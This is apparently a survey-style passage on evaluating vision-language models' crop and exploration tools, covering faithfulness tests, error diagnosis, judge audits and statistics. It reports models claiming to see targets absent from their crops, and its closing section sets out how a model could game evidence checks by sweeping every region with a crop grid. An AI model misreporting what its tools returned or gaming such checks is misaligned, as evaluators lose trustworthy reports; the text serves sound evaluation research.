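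*Evidence-RL* (2026) argues formally for a related point, that for a given question and answer, a reward calculated from the text alone carries no information about whether the model used the image, however capable the judge. But this limit applies only when comparing attempts that end in the same answer. Over many questions that can't be answered without the crop, a model that reads its crops will be right more often and receive more reward. A final-answer reward can therefore encourage a model to read its crops if the training questions require it.

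The same study compared two rewards, keeping the model, data and amount of training constant. One depended only on whether the answer was correct. The other also depended on how much more the model's support for its answer fell when the researchers erased a relevant object from its internal representation of the image than when they erased other regions. Across nine benchmarks, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 61.2% with the first reward and 73.8% with the second.

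That supports the hypothesis only indirectly, because the models answered from single images without a crop tool, and the outcome was accuracy rather than the effect of replacing evidence. The gain may also be unusually large. Qwen3.5-9B improved by an average of 11.3 points over its untrained version, while three other models trained with the same method improved by only 1.3 to 5.9 points over theirs.

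Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, studied crop tools directly. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B with a reward for correct answers only, and tested them with and without the tool at 21 points during training. They then divided the change in performance into two parts, the change in accuracy without the tool and the change in the tool's advantage:

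tool's share = change in the tool's advantage ÷ (change in accuracy without the tool + change in the tool's advantage)

Each change is a total over all of training, ignoring its sign. The tool's share was 0.30 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.22 for Qwen3-VL-8B, so most of what the models learned also helped them without the tool. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the 0.22 reflects a shrinking advantage from the tool, because accuracy without it improved faster. Training without any tool gave nearly the same tool-free accuracy as training with one (64.4% versus 63.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and 67.8% versus 68.1% for Qwen3-VL-8B).

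This fits the idea that answer-only training does little to teach models to use crops, but it doesn't show that such training teaches them to ignore crops. Zooming spoiled fewer answers as training went on, and when Qwen3-VL-8B corrected an answer by zooming, human and AI judges agreed in 93% of cases that the crop made sense as a reason. Performance on the hardest questions hardly improved. Ma and colleagues examined 99 cases in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B zoomed but still answered wrongly. The crop was wrong in 52, right but misused in 37, and right but still hard to read in 10.

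Rewarding tool use itself doesn't seem to help. Ma and colleagues added a simple bonus for calling the tool, which mainly changed how often the models called it. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* attributes the behaviour of DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner to this kind of reward, which encouraged zooming regardless of what the crops contained. If so, final-answer training alone can't be blamed for the behaviour of DeepEyes, the clearest example of a model that ignores its crops.

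To test their explanation, the same researchers trained copies of one starting model with different rewards. When the reward encouraged zooming, the share of crops containing enough evidence fell sharply. They also tried a reward that required another model to answer correctly from the crops alone and was higher for smaller crops. When this reward did not depend on crop size, the model learned to return very large regions, sometimes the whole image.

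With both conditions, the crops contained enough to answer the question in 75.9% of V\*Bench episodes, compared with 41.0% for Pixel Reasoner. But replacing the crops with wrong regions lowered accuracy by only 3.7 points, or a net seven of 191 questions, compared with 1.6 points for Pixel Reasoner. The training made the crops much more informative but the answers only slightly more dependent on them. A larger drop in accuracy may not be possible on an easy benchmark, because the model can answer most questions without any crop.

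### Models that misdescribe what the tool returned

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, put the blame on the training questions instead. They began by replacing the first crop in V\*Bench episodes with either a view of the target or a random region without it. A judge model then checked whether the next piece of reasoning correctly stated if the target was visible. The last three rows are versions of the researchers' own model, FaithTWI:

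| Model | Claimed to see an absent target | Denied seeing a visible target |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 98.8% | 1.6% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 56.9% | 2.3% |
| CodeV | 0.7% | 87.9% |
| FaithTWI | 2.2% | 8.7% |
| FaithTWI without question selection or the no-zoom bonus | 7.4% | 8.9% |
| FaithTWI without worked examples | 96.3% | 0.0% |

CodeV's developers trained it with a reward for cropping the right region, yet it usually denied seeing the target when the crop contained it. Like DeepEyes, it gave nearly the same description whatever the crop showed. Testing it only on crops without the target would have made it look almost perfect.

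The result again depends on what replaces the crop. Pixel Reasoner's output described the target as visible in 57% of random crops and 95% of plain black images. These figures cover only what the models wrote about a crop, and don't show whether it changed their final answers.

Zhao and colleagues then repeated DeepEyes' training to see when the problem arose. The model claimed to see an absent target in 51.7% of cases at the start of training and in 100% by the end. Over the same period, its V\*Bench accuracy without tools rose from 71.9% to 83.3%. They infer that as the model learned to answer more of the training questions from the whole image, it had less need to read its crops.

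To fix this, they kept choosing new questions during training. A question qualified only if the current model was more likely to answer it correctly when given the correct crop, and about 23% of the questions they checked qualified. They still rewarded final answers, with a bonus for answering correctly without zooming when the model could do so reliably. On the 8K version of HR-Bench, the finished model scored 77.3% with the zoom tool and 71.5% without it.

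The last two rows of the table suggest that question selection was not the main reason for the improvement. Without the selection and the bonus, the model still described 91.9% of the crops correctly, compared with 94.5% for the full method. Without the 1,000 worked examples that came before reinforcement learning, it described only 51.9% correctly, even with question selection. In those examples, the reasoning after each crop described the crop's contents and stated whether the target was visible, which is what the test measures.

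These results also suggest that final-answer rewards alone don't explain why models ignore their crops. The version without selection or the bonus was rewarded only for correct answers and formatting, yet it still described most crops accurately. Such a reward allows a model to ignore its crops, but whether it does seems to depend heavily on what it learned beforehand. For a firmer conclusion, researchers would have to vary the worked examples, the questions and the reward separately, then replace the crops on a benchmark that the models can't answer from the first view.

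## Comparing self-chosen views with supplied views

Suppose a model explores a kitchen and wrongly reports that the red kettle has its lid on. It may never have found a clear view of the kettle's rim, or it may have found one and misread it. An evaluator can distinguish these failures by repeating the question in a supplied-evidence condition, where the model is given the relevant views. If it now answers correctly, it probably failed to find a clear view the first time.

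To find out what interaction adds, the evaluator also needs a condition without it, such as the starting view alone or a fixed set of views chosen without knowing the answer. Two subtractions then give rough estimates:

value of choosing = accuracy with self-chosen views − accuracy with fixed views

room for better choices = accuracy with supplied views − accuracy with self-chosen views

### Five versions of the same 139 questions

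Ran and colleagues compared self-chosen with supplied views on 139 ROAM-Bench questions about identifying objects, counting, distances and directions. Seven models answered every question under five conditions, giving 973 answers per condition. The first condition reused the answers from the original episodes. In the other four, each model gave one new answer per question and could take no further actions.

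| What the model received before answering | Correct | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Its own views, as in the original episode | 45.2% (440) | – |
| Its own views, with all relevant pictures from its episode returned | 49.4% (481) | 4.2 points |
| Its own views, with target views from other episodes added | 58.4% (568) | 8.9 points |
| A complete set of new views, replacing its own views and notes | 64.9% (631) | 6.5 points |
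| The same complete set, with depth and camera position | 77.6% (755) | 12.7 points |

Showing the model its earlier pictures again can restore views that had dropped out of its recent history. For the complete set, the researchers generated up to 40 pictures from the scene, covering every target, and shuffled them.

Each gain estimates something useful, but more than one thing changes in most of the steps:

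| Step | What the gain estimates | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Returning earlier pictures | The cost of losing or overlooking evidence the model already had | The model gets a second attempt, and the evaluator has picked out the relevant pictures |
| Adding target views | The cost of not finding the right views | The number of pictures, and some may be better views of objects the model had already seen |
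| Switching to the complete set | The combined effect of better coverage and a fresh start | The model loses its notes and route, and the prompt tells it to match objects that appear in several pictures |
| Adding depth and camera position | The value of measurements | Nothing in the pictures or their order |

The last comparison is the cleanest, but it can't separate the value of depth from that of camera position because the researchers added both at once.

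The averages also hide large differences between models:

| Model | Own views | Earlier pictures returned | Target views added | Complete set | With depth and position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.8% | 75.5% | 78.4% | 79.1% | 84.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.3% | 61.2% | 64.0% | 69.8% | 92.1% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 44.6% | 51.8% | 72.7% | 73.4% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 32.4% | 41.7% | 56.8% | 80.6% |

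Kimi K3.1 Pro gained most from the target views, which suggests that it often failed to find the right ones. GPT-6.1 Sol gained most from the measurements and overtook GPT-6 Astra once it had them. GPT-6 Astra gained little at any step, partly because it had fewer errors left to fix.

### Why the gains are not shares of blame

The original episodes produced 533 wrong answers. The experiment can't support using the gains to divide these errors by cause, which would attribute 41 to forgetting, 87 to poor searching, 63 to a confused history and 124 to missing measurements, with 218 unassigned.

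One problem is that the split depends on the order of the steps. Suppose 20 questions need both a missing view and a depth reading. If the evaluator adds the view first, nothing improves, and the depth reading then appears to fix all 20. If the evaluator adds the depth reading first, the view appears to fix them all.

Ran and colleagues also had no baseline in which the models answered again with unchanged inputs, so some of the 4.2-point gain from returning earlier pictures may come from the second attempt. The totals show only net changes, so some answers may have got worse even where the total improved.

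The 12.7-point gain from adding depth readings shows how much they would help, which matters to someone designing a robot. It doesn't show that a model overlooked evidence it had, because the models had no depth readings in the original episodes.

### Active, passive and ideal views

ESI-Bench compares models given active, passive and ideal input across 10 categories of spatial task. With active input, the model chooses what to do and see. With passive input, it works with views it didn't choose, and with ideal input, it doesn't need to search. Hong and colleagues conclude that most failures come from "action blindness" rather than weak perception. A model chooses a poor action, gets a poor view, and then makes further errors because of it.

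The ROAM-Bench results fit that explanation less well. Supplying the complete set of views reduced wrong answers from 533 to 342, so most of the errors remained when the models no longer had to search. The two benchmarks use different tasks, and the benefit of complete views also depends on the model. They raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 29.5 points but GPT-6 Astra's by only 4.3. Evaluators should therefore run the ideal-view condition on their own questions before attributing errors to a model's choice of views.

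Extra spatial information can also lower performance, as Hong and colleagues found with imperfect 3D reconstructions. ROAM-Bench's depth readings came directly from the simulator, so a robot that has to estimate depth may gain less than 12.7 points, or lose accuracy.

All seven ROAM-Bench models did worse with the views they chose than with the complete set. The researchers used the targets' locations to build that set, so the result doesn't show that the models would have done better without exploring. A fairer comparison would be a fixed sweep, such as four pictures from the middle of every room, with about as many pictures in total as the model collected itself. If the model scores higher with the sweep, its own choices are lowering its score. On the counting questions in E3VS-Bench, the weakest model did worse with views it chose than with random ones.

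### Chosen crops and ideal crops

The same comparison works for zooming. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *The Perceptual Bandwidth Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, tested Qwen3-VL-30B on 150 questions about very large remote-sensing images, which show the ground from above. The model scored 45.1% when it chose its own crops and 68.0% when it received crops marked by people, so choosing better crops could add about 23 points. Even with the human-marked crops, it answered 32% of the questions incorrectly. In one case, the crop clearly showed four orange structures and the model counted three.

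To improve the choices, the researchers built FOVEA, which adjusts each crop before the model receives it. It rests on a simple trade-off:

value of a crop = chance that it contains the target × chance that the target is readable

A larger crop is more likely to include the evidence, but the model is less likely to read it correctly. FOVEA estimates the chance of both by generating several variants of the requested crop and asking the model whether each contains enough to answer the question. The most thorough version also simulates where the model would zoom next. That version scored 54.7%, closing about two fifths of the gap to ideal crops, but used 9.5 times as many input tokens and 55 times as many output tokens as the ordinary agent.

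Liu and colleagues also sorted the errors on 50 questions by where they arose. They did this once with a single starting proposal from the model and once with nine, creating three variants of each proposal:

| Result | One proposal | Nine proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 25 | 27 |
| The right region was never among the candidates | 25 | 7 |
| The right region was available but not selected | 0 | 3 |
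| The right region was selected but the answer was wrong | 0 | 13 |

With one proposal, every error looks like a failure to find the right region. Using nine proposals removed 18 of those failures but added only two correct answers. The other 16 errors reappeared at later steps, mostly in reading or interpreting the crop. The first step to fail may therefore not be the only cause of an error, and fixing it may only expose a later failure.

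Supplying an ideal crop may not give the highest score either. On the same 50 questions, which ask about an object's position, the model scored 52% when given an ideal crop and its coordinates. In a different set-up, it scored 66% after exploring in several steps. When the researchers kept those crops but removed the reasoning the model had written between them, accuracy fell to 48%. Replacing a model's history with clean views may therefore remove useful reasoning, even though the fresh start in ROAM-Bench came with a gain.

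On broader benchmarks, choosing crops brought small gains or none. The next table compares three ways of using Qwen3-VL-30B. The last is RAP, an earlier method that retrieves relevant parts of the image:

| Benchmark | Whole image, no tools | Model chooses crops | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| V\*Bench | 81.2% | 83.8% | 86.4% |
| HR-Bench, 8K version | 75.9% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite | 48.2% | 51.1% | 40.8% |
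| CV-Bench | 81.2% | 81.3% | 72.2% |

RAP helped on two tests built around small details, but on the other two it scored 7.4 and 9.0 points lower than one look at the whole image. CV-Bench includes questions about depth and the arrangement of objects, so selecting parts of the image may have removed context the model needed. The agent in the middle column could also use tools for detecting objects and estimating depth, so its gains don't come from cropping alone.

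### Evidence that the question does not mention

A model that can find a detail when told to look for it may not look for it unprompted. In *Position*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) introduce V-IRD, a set of 162 questions that tests for this difference. A typical question asks how tall a bottle is without mentioning that the picture also contains an object of standard size, such as an ID card.

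The researchers first checked that models could recognise these clues and knew the facts needed to use them. Commercial models recognised all of the clues when asked directly and correctly answered 96% of the questions about their properties. But when the question didn't mention the clue, GPT-5.2 came within 5% of the right value on only 14% of the length questions, compared with 40% for people. Averaged over all ten types of question, GPT-5.2 scored 47% and people 66%. GPT-5.2 did much better on temperature, at 93%, where ice or steam often reveals the answer.

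Huang and colleagues blame a lack of "agency", meaning that models don't search for evidence on their own initiative. They examined the reasoning that six models wrote about ten cluttered pictures. Of the 50 wrong answers, 39 had reasoning that never mentioned the relevant clue, seven had reasoning that mentioned it without using it, and four had calculation errors. This evidence is suggestive, but a model can notice or use a clue without writing about it.

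A better test is to add the missing hint and see if the answer improves. For the same ten pictures, the researchers named the clue, then said which property to check, and finally supplied the relevant facts. Medium-sized models improved, small ones barely changed, and large ones stayed level or got worse. If failing to inspect the pictures were the main problem, the hints should have helped the large models too. The researchers suggest that the hints conflicted with what those models had already learned. The models may also be bad at measuring, which the preliminary checks didn't test. A model that can state the width of an ID card may still be unable to use the card to measure a bottle.

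An evaluator can apply the same idea to the kettle by asking both "Does the red kettle have its lid?" and "Is the red kettle ready to use?", which doesn't mention the lid. A model that answers only the first question correctly can detect the missing lid but doesn't check for it unprompted.

### Reading the facts and reasoning from them

Some errors appear only when a model has to read an image and reason about it in one response. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models*, built StateLens to find them. It makes three separate requests for each question:

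1. Extract: the model receives the image and lists the facts needed, such as the values of two bars.
2. Solve: the model receives the correct facts as text, without the image, and works out the answer.
3. Direct: the model receives the image and answers the question.

If a model passes the first two and fails the third, the researchers call it a composition failure. These are the results for three of the five open models on 1,077 questions about charts:

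| Model | Extract | Solve | Direct | Direct errors that are composition failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.1% | 86.8% | 63.5% | 40.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 99.5% | 65.6% | 72.4% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 90.3% | 97.6% | 66.6% | 75.6% |

The three accuracies alone give only a range for how common composition failures are. Qwen2.5-VL-7B must have passed both Extract and Solve on at least 67.9% of questions (81.1 + 86.8 − 100), but it passed Direct on only 63.5%. Composition failures therefore affect at least 4.4% of all questions and at most 36.5%, the share it failed on Direct. Matching the three results question by question gives the actual figure, 14.7%.

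Splitting the task can help without any training. When the researchers passed Qwen3.5-9B's own extracted facts to the Solve request, its accuracy rose from 65.6% to 90.6%. Training models to write the facts before the answer fixed 90.2–99.6% of the composition failures. Training on answers alone fixed 58.5–88.9%, which means that much of the improvement came from practice with this kind of question.

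The problem may be smaller outside this test, which builds its questions from templates. On 443 questions written by people, composition failures made up 23.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's direct errors, compared with 40.2% on the templated ones.

A correct answer doesn't guarantee correct facts. After the models had learned to write the facts before answering, 2.7–6.3% of their correct answers about charts still contained a wrong fact, as did 6.9–18.2% of their correct answers on a more varied set of tasks. In one example, the model miscounted one of three groups of objects but still correctly identified the middle-sized group. Wang and colleagues could detect these errors because they had the correct facts for every question.

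### Diagnosing the kettle question

The kettle question doesn't need depth readings, although a question about whether a lid fits the kettle might. An evaluator could diagnose it in six steps:

1. Make two copies of the kitchen, one with the lid on the red kettle and one with it missing. Run the model several times in each, both from the starting view alone and with exploration.
2. For each wrong answer after exploration, repeat the final request with the same inputs.
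3. Return the clearest view of the rim from the model's own inspection record, if it has one.
4. Add a clear view of the rim from another episode, and keep the model's history.
5. Start again with only the question and that clear view.
6. Ask the model to describe the top of the kettle. Separately, tell it in words what is there, remove the image, and ask whether the kettle has its lid.

If exploring works no better than the starting view across the two copies, interaction isn't helping with this question. Otherwise, the first change that reliably corrects the answer points to the likely problem:

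| Result | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| Repeating the request corrects the answer | Variation between attempts |
| Returning an earlier view corrects it | The model saw the rim but lost or overlooked the picture |
| Only adding a new view corrects it | The model didn't find a good enough view |
| Only starting again corrects it | Earlier pictures or notes misled the model |
| Nothing corrects it, but the model passes both parts of step 6 | The model can read the evidence and reason from it, but not in one response |
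| Nothing corrects it, and the description is wrong | The model misreads the top of the kettle |
| Nothing corrects it, and the model answers wrongly from the words alone | The model misunderstands the question or reasons badly from the facts |

Even if the new view in step 4 doesn't help, the model may have searched badly, because a second failure can hide the effect of a bad search. The inspection record can settle this by showing whether the model ever received a readable view of the rim.

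## Auditing judges, human baselines and sample sizes

A static test needs little more than a correct answer key. An interactive test may also have a simulated user, a rule checker, an automatic evidence check and a model that marks the answers, and all of them make mistakes. An auditor should measure those mistakes before blaming a wrong answer on the model under test.

### Simulated users and rule checkers

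In AMIGO, the dress-guessing game, everything the model learns about the target comes from a simulated user. To check its replies, Wang and Mahjoubfar had a fashion expert answer 500 of the same questions from the same pictures, and the expert agreed with the simulated user on 95.2% of them. A second simulated user, built on a different model, answered 3,327 questions and agreed on 90.8%. Some disagreements are probably matters of opinion, such as whether a waist counts as fitted, so the true error rate may be lower than the disagreement rates.

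Even a small error rate adds up over an episode. If each reply has a 95.2% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all nine replies in an episode are right is:

0.952⁹ ≈ 0.64

At 90.8% it would be 0.42. Real errors probably cluster on vague questions and hard-to-read dresses, in which case more episodes would escape them.

To measure the effect of one wrong reply, Wang and Mahjoubfar took episodes that had ended in a verified correct guess, reversed one randomly chosen yes-or-no reply, and let the model continue from there. Gemma4-31B still named the right dress 59% of the time and Step3-VL-10B 30%, with the other three models in between. One wrong reply therefore turned 41–70% of these successes into failures, although a few might have failed on a second attempt anyway.

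Together, the two results suggest that the simulated user's mistakes make Gemma4-31B fail roughly a tenth of the episodes it would otherwise complete. Its successful episodes have about six replies, so about a quarter of such episodes would contain a wrong reply, and the estimate assumes that the model fails 41% of those. A model that asks more questions or recovers less often would fail more of them, so these mistakes can also affect the ranking.

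The simulated user also runs on Qwen3-VL-235B, one of the five models in the comparison. When that model plays, it in effect answers its own questions, and the verification rule compares its judgements with its own replies. The second simulated user, Qwen3.5-397B, is also in the comparison. Qwen3-VL-235B didn't come first, so any advantage was limited, but it would be safer to use a model from outside the comparison.

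AMIGO's rule checker, which rejects invalid questions, agreed with human reviewers on 94% of 1,000 questions. In 51 of the 60 mismatches, it let through a question the reviewers considered invalid. The paper reports 86.1% precision and 97.2% recall for invalid questions, but those figures fit the 51 mismatches only if precision and recall are swapped. The checker would then have caught 316 of 367 invalid questions (86%), and the rest would have received answers. This leniency favours models that break the rules often. Based on the audit's rates for each model, about 10% of Gemma4-12B's turns at a similarity threshold of 0.4 were invalid questions that got through, compared with about 1% of Gemma4-31B's.

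### Evidence checks and answer judges

Ran and colleagues audited the evidence checks in ROAM-Bench by having one annotator review 200 episodes without seeing the model's name, its final answer or the software's verdict. The annotator agreed with the software on required evidence in 97.4% of the episodes that could be rated, and on the stronger check in 93.3%:

| Check | Both passed it | Both failed it | Only the software passed it | Only the annotator passed it |
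|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required evidence | 109 | 82 | 2 | 3 |
| Stronger check | 82 | 99 | 5 | 8 |

These errors are too few to overturn the main findings. The annotator rejected 5 of the 87 episodes that the software passed on the stronger check. At that rate, about 46 of the 800 passing episodes in the full results would lack the evidence. Even if all 46 ended in wrong answers, 244 of the 290 supported wrong answers would remain.

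Because the annotator applied the same rules as the software, the audit shows that the software follows the rules, not whether the rules require the right evidence. The path-integration rule, for instance, required views of landmarks that the models didn't need. With only one annotator, the audit also can't show how often people disagree. In a separate review of whether objects could be located in the recorded views, two sets of judgements matched in only 65 of 76 cases.

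*VisualNeedle* has a more obvious conflict of interest. Its software first compares each answer with the reference answer. If they don't match, Gemini 3.1 Pro decides whether they mean the same thing, and Gemini 3.1 Pro is also the top-scoring contestant. The researchers therefore had three reviewers re-mark 1,800 responses from six runs:

| Run | Automatic marking | Human marking |
|---|---|---|
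| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.0% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, main run | 55.3% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, extra run | 53.0% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.0% | 43.0% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 38.0% | 34.0% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 33.3% | 28.7% |

Human and automatic marking agreed on 96.4% of responses. In 61 of the 64 disagreements, the automatic marking was too lenient, for example by accepting "A Hello Kitty doll" when the answer was "Cat". The scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the judge, fell least under human marking, so there is no sign that it favoured its own answers. But four of the six runs came from Gemini models and none from GPT, Kimi or Qwen models, so the audit can't show whether the judge marks other companies' answers the same way.

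A lenient judge helps weak models most, because they give more wrong answers for it to accept. The automatic marking accepted 61 of 1,007 wrong answers (6.1%) and rejected 3 of 793 right ones (0.4%). An evaluator can use these rates to correct a score:

corrected accuracy = (judged accuracy − 0.061) ÷ (1 − 0.061 − 0.004)

This correction lowers Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 56.0% to about 53%. It would also lower GPT-5.4's from 31.2% to about 27% and Qwen3-VL-235B's from 11.4% to about 6%, but these two corrections are speculative because nobody audited those models and their rates may differ.

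### What the human scores mean

Twelve people from outside the *VisualNeedle* team provided its human baseline, and three of them answered each question. They could zoom and pan freely over the full-resolution image and had up to five minutes per question. The majority answer was correct on 189 of the 300 questions (63.0%), and at least one of the three people answered correctly on 224 (74.7%).

The paper doesn't report the average person's score, but these two figures give a range for it. If a correct majority means at least two correct answers, two or three people were right on 189 questions, exactly one on 35, and nobody on 76. Between 413 and 602 of the 900 individual answers were therefore correct, so the average person scored between 45.9% and 66.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average over single attempts, 56.0%, is near the middle of that range, so we can't tell from the published figures whether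 it is better or worse than one person working alone.

The 63.0% is what three people achieve by voting, so the fair comparison would be the majority answer from three runs of the model. The 74.7% is closer to a ceiling, since it counts the questions that at least one person could answer in the time allowed. The other 76 questions may be very hard, but some may have unclear wording or a wrong reference answer, so an auditor should reread all 76 first.

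ROAM-Bench's human score of 84% comes from one attempt at each of 100 tasks. This is enough to show that people can do most of the tasks with the same controls as the models. But with only one attempt per task, a failure could mean either that the task is hard or that the person struggled with the controls. The models' published scores also cover all 250 tasks, so scoring GPT-6 Astra on the same 100 would give a cleaner comparison.

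AMIGO compares its models with chance instead of with people. A low score at the strictest similarity threshold could therefore mean that the model sees poorly, or that the dresses are hard for anyone to tell apart.

### How much 300 questions can show

A score on 300 questions is an estimate of how the model would do on all questions of that kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formula for its uncertainty, where p is the accuracy and n is the number of questions:

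standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

95% interval = p ± 1.96 × standard error

Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 56% on 300 questions has a standard error of 2.9 points, which gives a 95% interval of 56.0 ± 5.6. The interval for the human majority vote is about as wide. If the two scores came from independent samples, the gap between them would be 7.0 ± 7.8 points, which includes zero. On this calculation, *VisualNeedle* doesn't clearly establish that a majority vote of three people beats Gemini 3.1 Pro.

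The calculation ignores the fact that both answered the same questions. A paired test uses this by looking at the questions on which the two differ. If one side alone is right on a questions and the other alone is right on b, the standard error of the gap is:

√(a + b − (a − b)² ÷ n) ÷ n

*VisualNeedle* gives the numbers needed to test its crop tool in this way, because it counts the answers that each model corrected and spoiled:

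| Model | Corrected | Spoiled | Net gain, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 129 | 15 | 38.0 ± 6.6 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 75 | 20 | 18.3 ± 6.0 points |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 26 | 17 | 3.0 ± 4.3 points |

The tool clearly helps the first two models. Qwen3-VL-235B's small gain could be due to the choice of questions.

The paper doesn't give the same counts for Gemini 3.1 Pro and the human majority, whose scores are 21 questions apart. A paired test would find that gap significant if they disagreed on fewer than about 116 of the 300 questions. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on about 145. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) suggests that the standard error of a paired gap is roughly that of one model's own score. By that rule of thumb, the interval would be ± 5.6 points and the 7-point gap would be significant. But the rule comes from comparing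 language models with each other, and people may find different questions hard than models do.

Repeating the test on the same questions doesn't remove this uncertainty. *VisualNeedle* ran each model three times and gives Qwen3-VL-235B's gain from the tool as 3.1 ± 0.5 points, an interval about a ninth as wide as the one in the table. As the paper's appendix acknowledges, this interval covers only how much the model's answers vary on these 300 questions. If the researchers happened to pick questions that suit the tool, the measured gain is too high in every run.

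Miller calculates that, when answers are scored right or wrong and question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to certain, answering every question twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third and answering four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions and shrinks only if the evaluator adds more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 7-point gap at these scores, an evaluator would need about 770 questions for each side if the samples were independent, or about 470 in a paired test if the two sides disagreed on 30% of questions.

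Questions that share a scene add less information than questions about separate scenes. ROAM-Bench's 250 tasks take place in only 27 environments, and a confusing floor plan can make a model fail several tasks. Ran and colleagues therefore resample whole environments. Their interval for GPT-6 Astra's strict success runs from 61.1% to 77.0%, about 40% wider than if the tasks were treated as independent. The model's 22.4-point lead over GPT-6.1 Sol has an interval from 15.8 to 28.8 points, well above zero.

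Published error bars often leave out some of these sources of error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40–60% too small. Evaluators can use *evalci* (2026), a Python library, to calculate paired and clustered intervals from saved results.

### Call limits, settings and prompts

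An evaluator also has to decide how many actions to allow, and this can change which model scores highest. With no crops allowed in *VisualNeedle*, Doubao-Seed-1.8 scores 17.9% and its successor, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, scores 13.1%. With up to 100 crops per question, the successor scores 36.8% and Doubao-Seed-1.8 scores 31.8%.

Limits between those extremes can also affect how models rank. At a threshold of 0.4 in AMIGO, Gemma4-12B and Step3-VL-10B are almost tied, at 7.5% and 7.4%, but Gemma4-12B's correct episodes take about 15 turns and Step3-VL-10B's take about eight. If the limit were 12 questions instead of 20, Gemma4-12B would probably lose most of its correct answers and fall behind, unless it adapted to the shorter game. The rule checker rejects the questions in about half of Gemma4-12B's turns, so it would benefit more than any other model if rejected questions didn't count toward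 the limit.

Reasoning settings can have a similar effect. AMIGO turned off optional reasoning in its main comparison but left Step3-VL-10B with its default reasoning. At a threshold of 0.8, Gemma4-31B led Step3-VL-10B by 9.8% to 7.6% on correct and verified answers. With reasoning turned on, Gemma4-31B's score fell to 7.5%. The differences are small, but a reader who saw only the main table wouldn't know that the two models had run with different reasoning settings.

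Image size needs the same care, because a ranking made with every provider's default setting may partly reflect those defaults. Prompt wording also matters. In the robot-arm tests by Bhat and colleagues, repeated advice to keep searching widened Kimi K3's lead over Claude Opus 4.8 from 15 points to 24.5. An evaluator who changes any of these settings should rerun every model, not just the one that seemed to need the change.

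### Passing the evidence check by looking at everything

A model could meet the evidence requirement by looking at every surface in the kitchen, including the rim of the red kettle, and still give the answer it would have given anyway, without using any of that evidence.

Some scoring rules make this very easy. The overlap score from Li and colleagues, for example, accepts a crop of the whole image. Stricter rules make it more laborious but still possible. In a square image of *VisualNeedle*'s average size, a ten-by-ten grid of overlapping crops, each 400 pixels wide, would use exactly the 100 calls allowed. Any target up to about 140 pixels wide would fit entirely inside at least one crop, and most targets are smaller than that. A model that followed this grid on every question would appear to find the evidence almost every time without searching for anything in particular.

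ROAM-Bench closes one loophole by counting repeated views from nearly the same position only once. But its limit of 25 actions per room still lets a model walk in and look all the way round. That doesn't show current models sweep scenes this way deliberately. The risk would grow if developers used an evidence score as a training reward, because sweeping reliably earns it.

Cost measures make such a strategy visible. For *VisualNeedle*, dividing crops per question by accuracy gives 6.6 crops per correct answer for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 35 for GPT-5.4, although the two models received a crop containing the target about equally often. Ran and colleagues calculate a similar figure for strict successes, including the actions spent on failures:

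| Model | Actions per episode | Actions per successful episode | All actions ÷ successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 44 | 44 | 63 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 51 | 46 | 109 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53 | 44 | 133 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74 | 41 | 386 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 66 | 36 | 637 |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would rank as the most efficient model in the middle column, because it succeeds mostly on tasks that need few actions. But the last column shows that it uses about ten times as many actions per success as GPT-6 Astra. People used 64 actions per success on their 100 tasks, almost the same as GPT-6 Astra.

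Counting actions doesn't fully measure the resources a model uses. In ROAM-Bench, a model can retrieve up to 12 old images before each decision without using an action, so the evaluator should also report the number of images and tokens.

Some questions, such as whether a kitchen has any red kettles, require a full search, so a high number of actions isn't always a sign of gaming either. A penalty for every extra view would reward a model for giving up early. The evaluator needs to know how much looking each task requires. Ran and colleagues already generate a route that solves each task, to check that the task is possible. Dividing the number of actions a model takes by the length of that route would show whether the question required searching a whole house or the model does so for every question.
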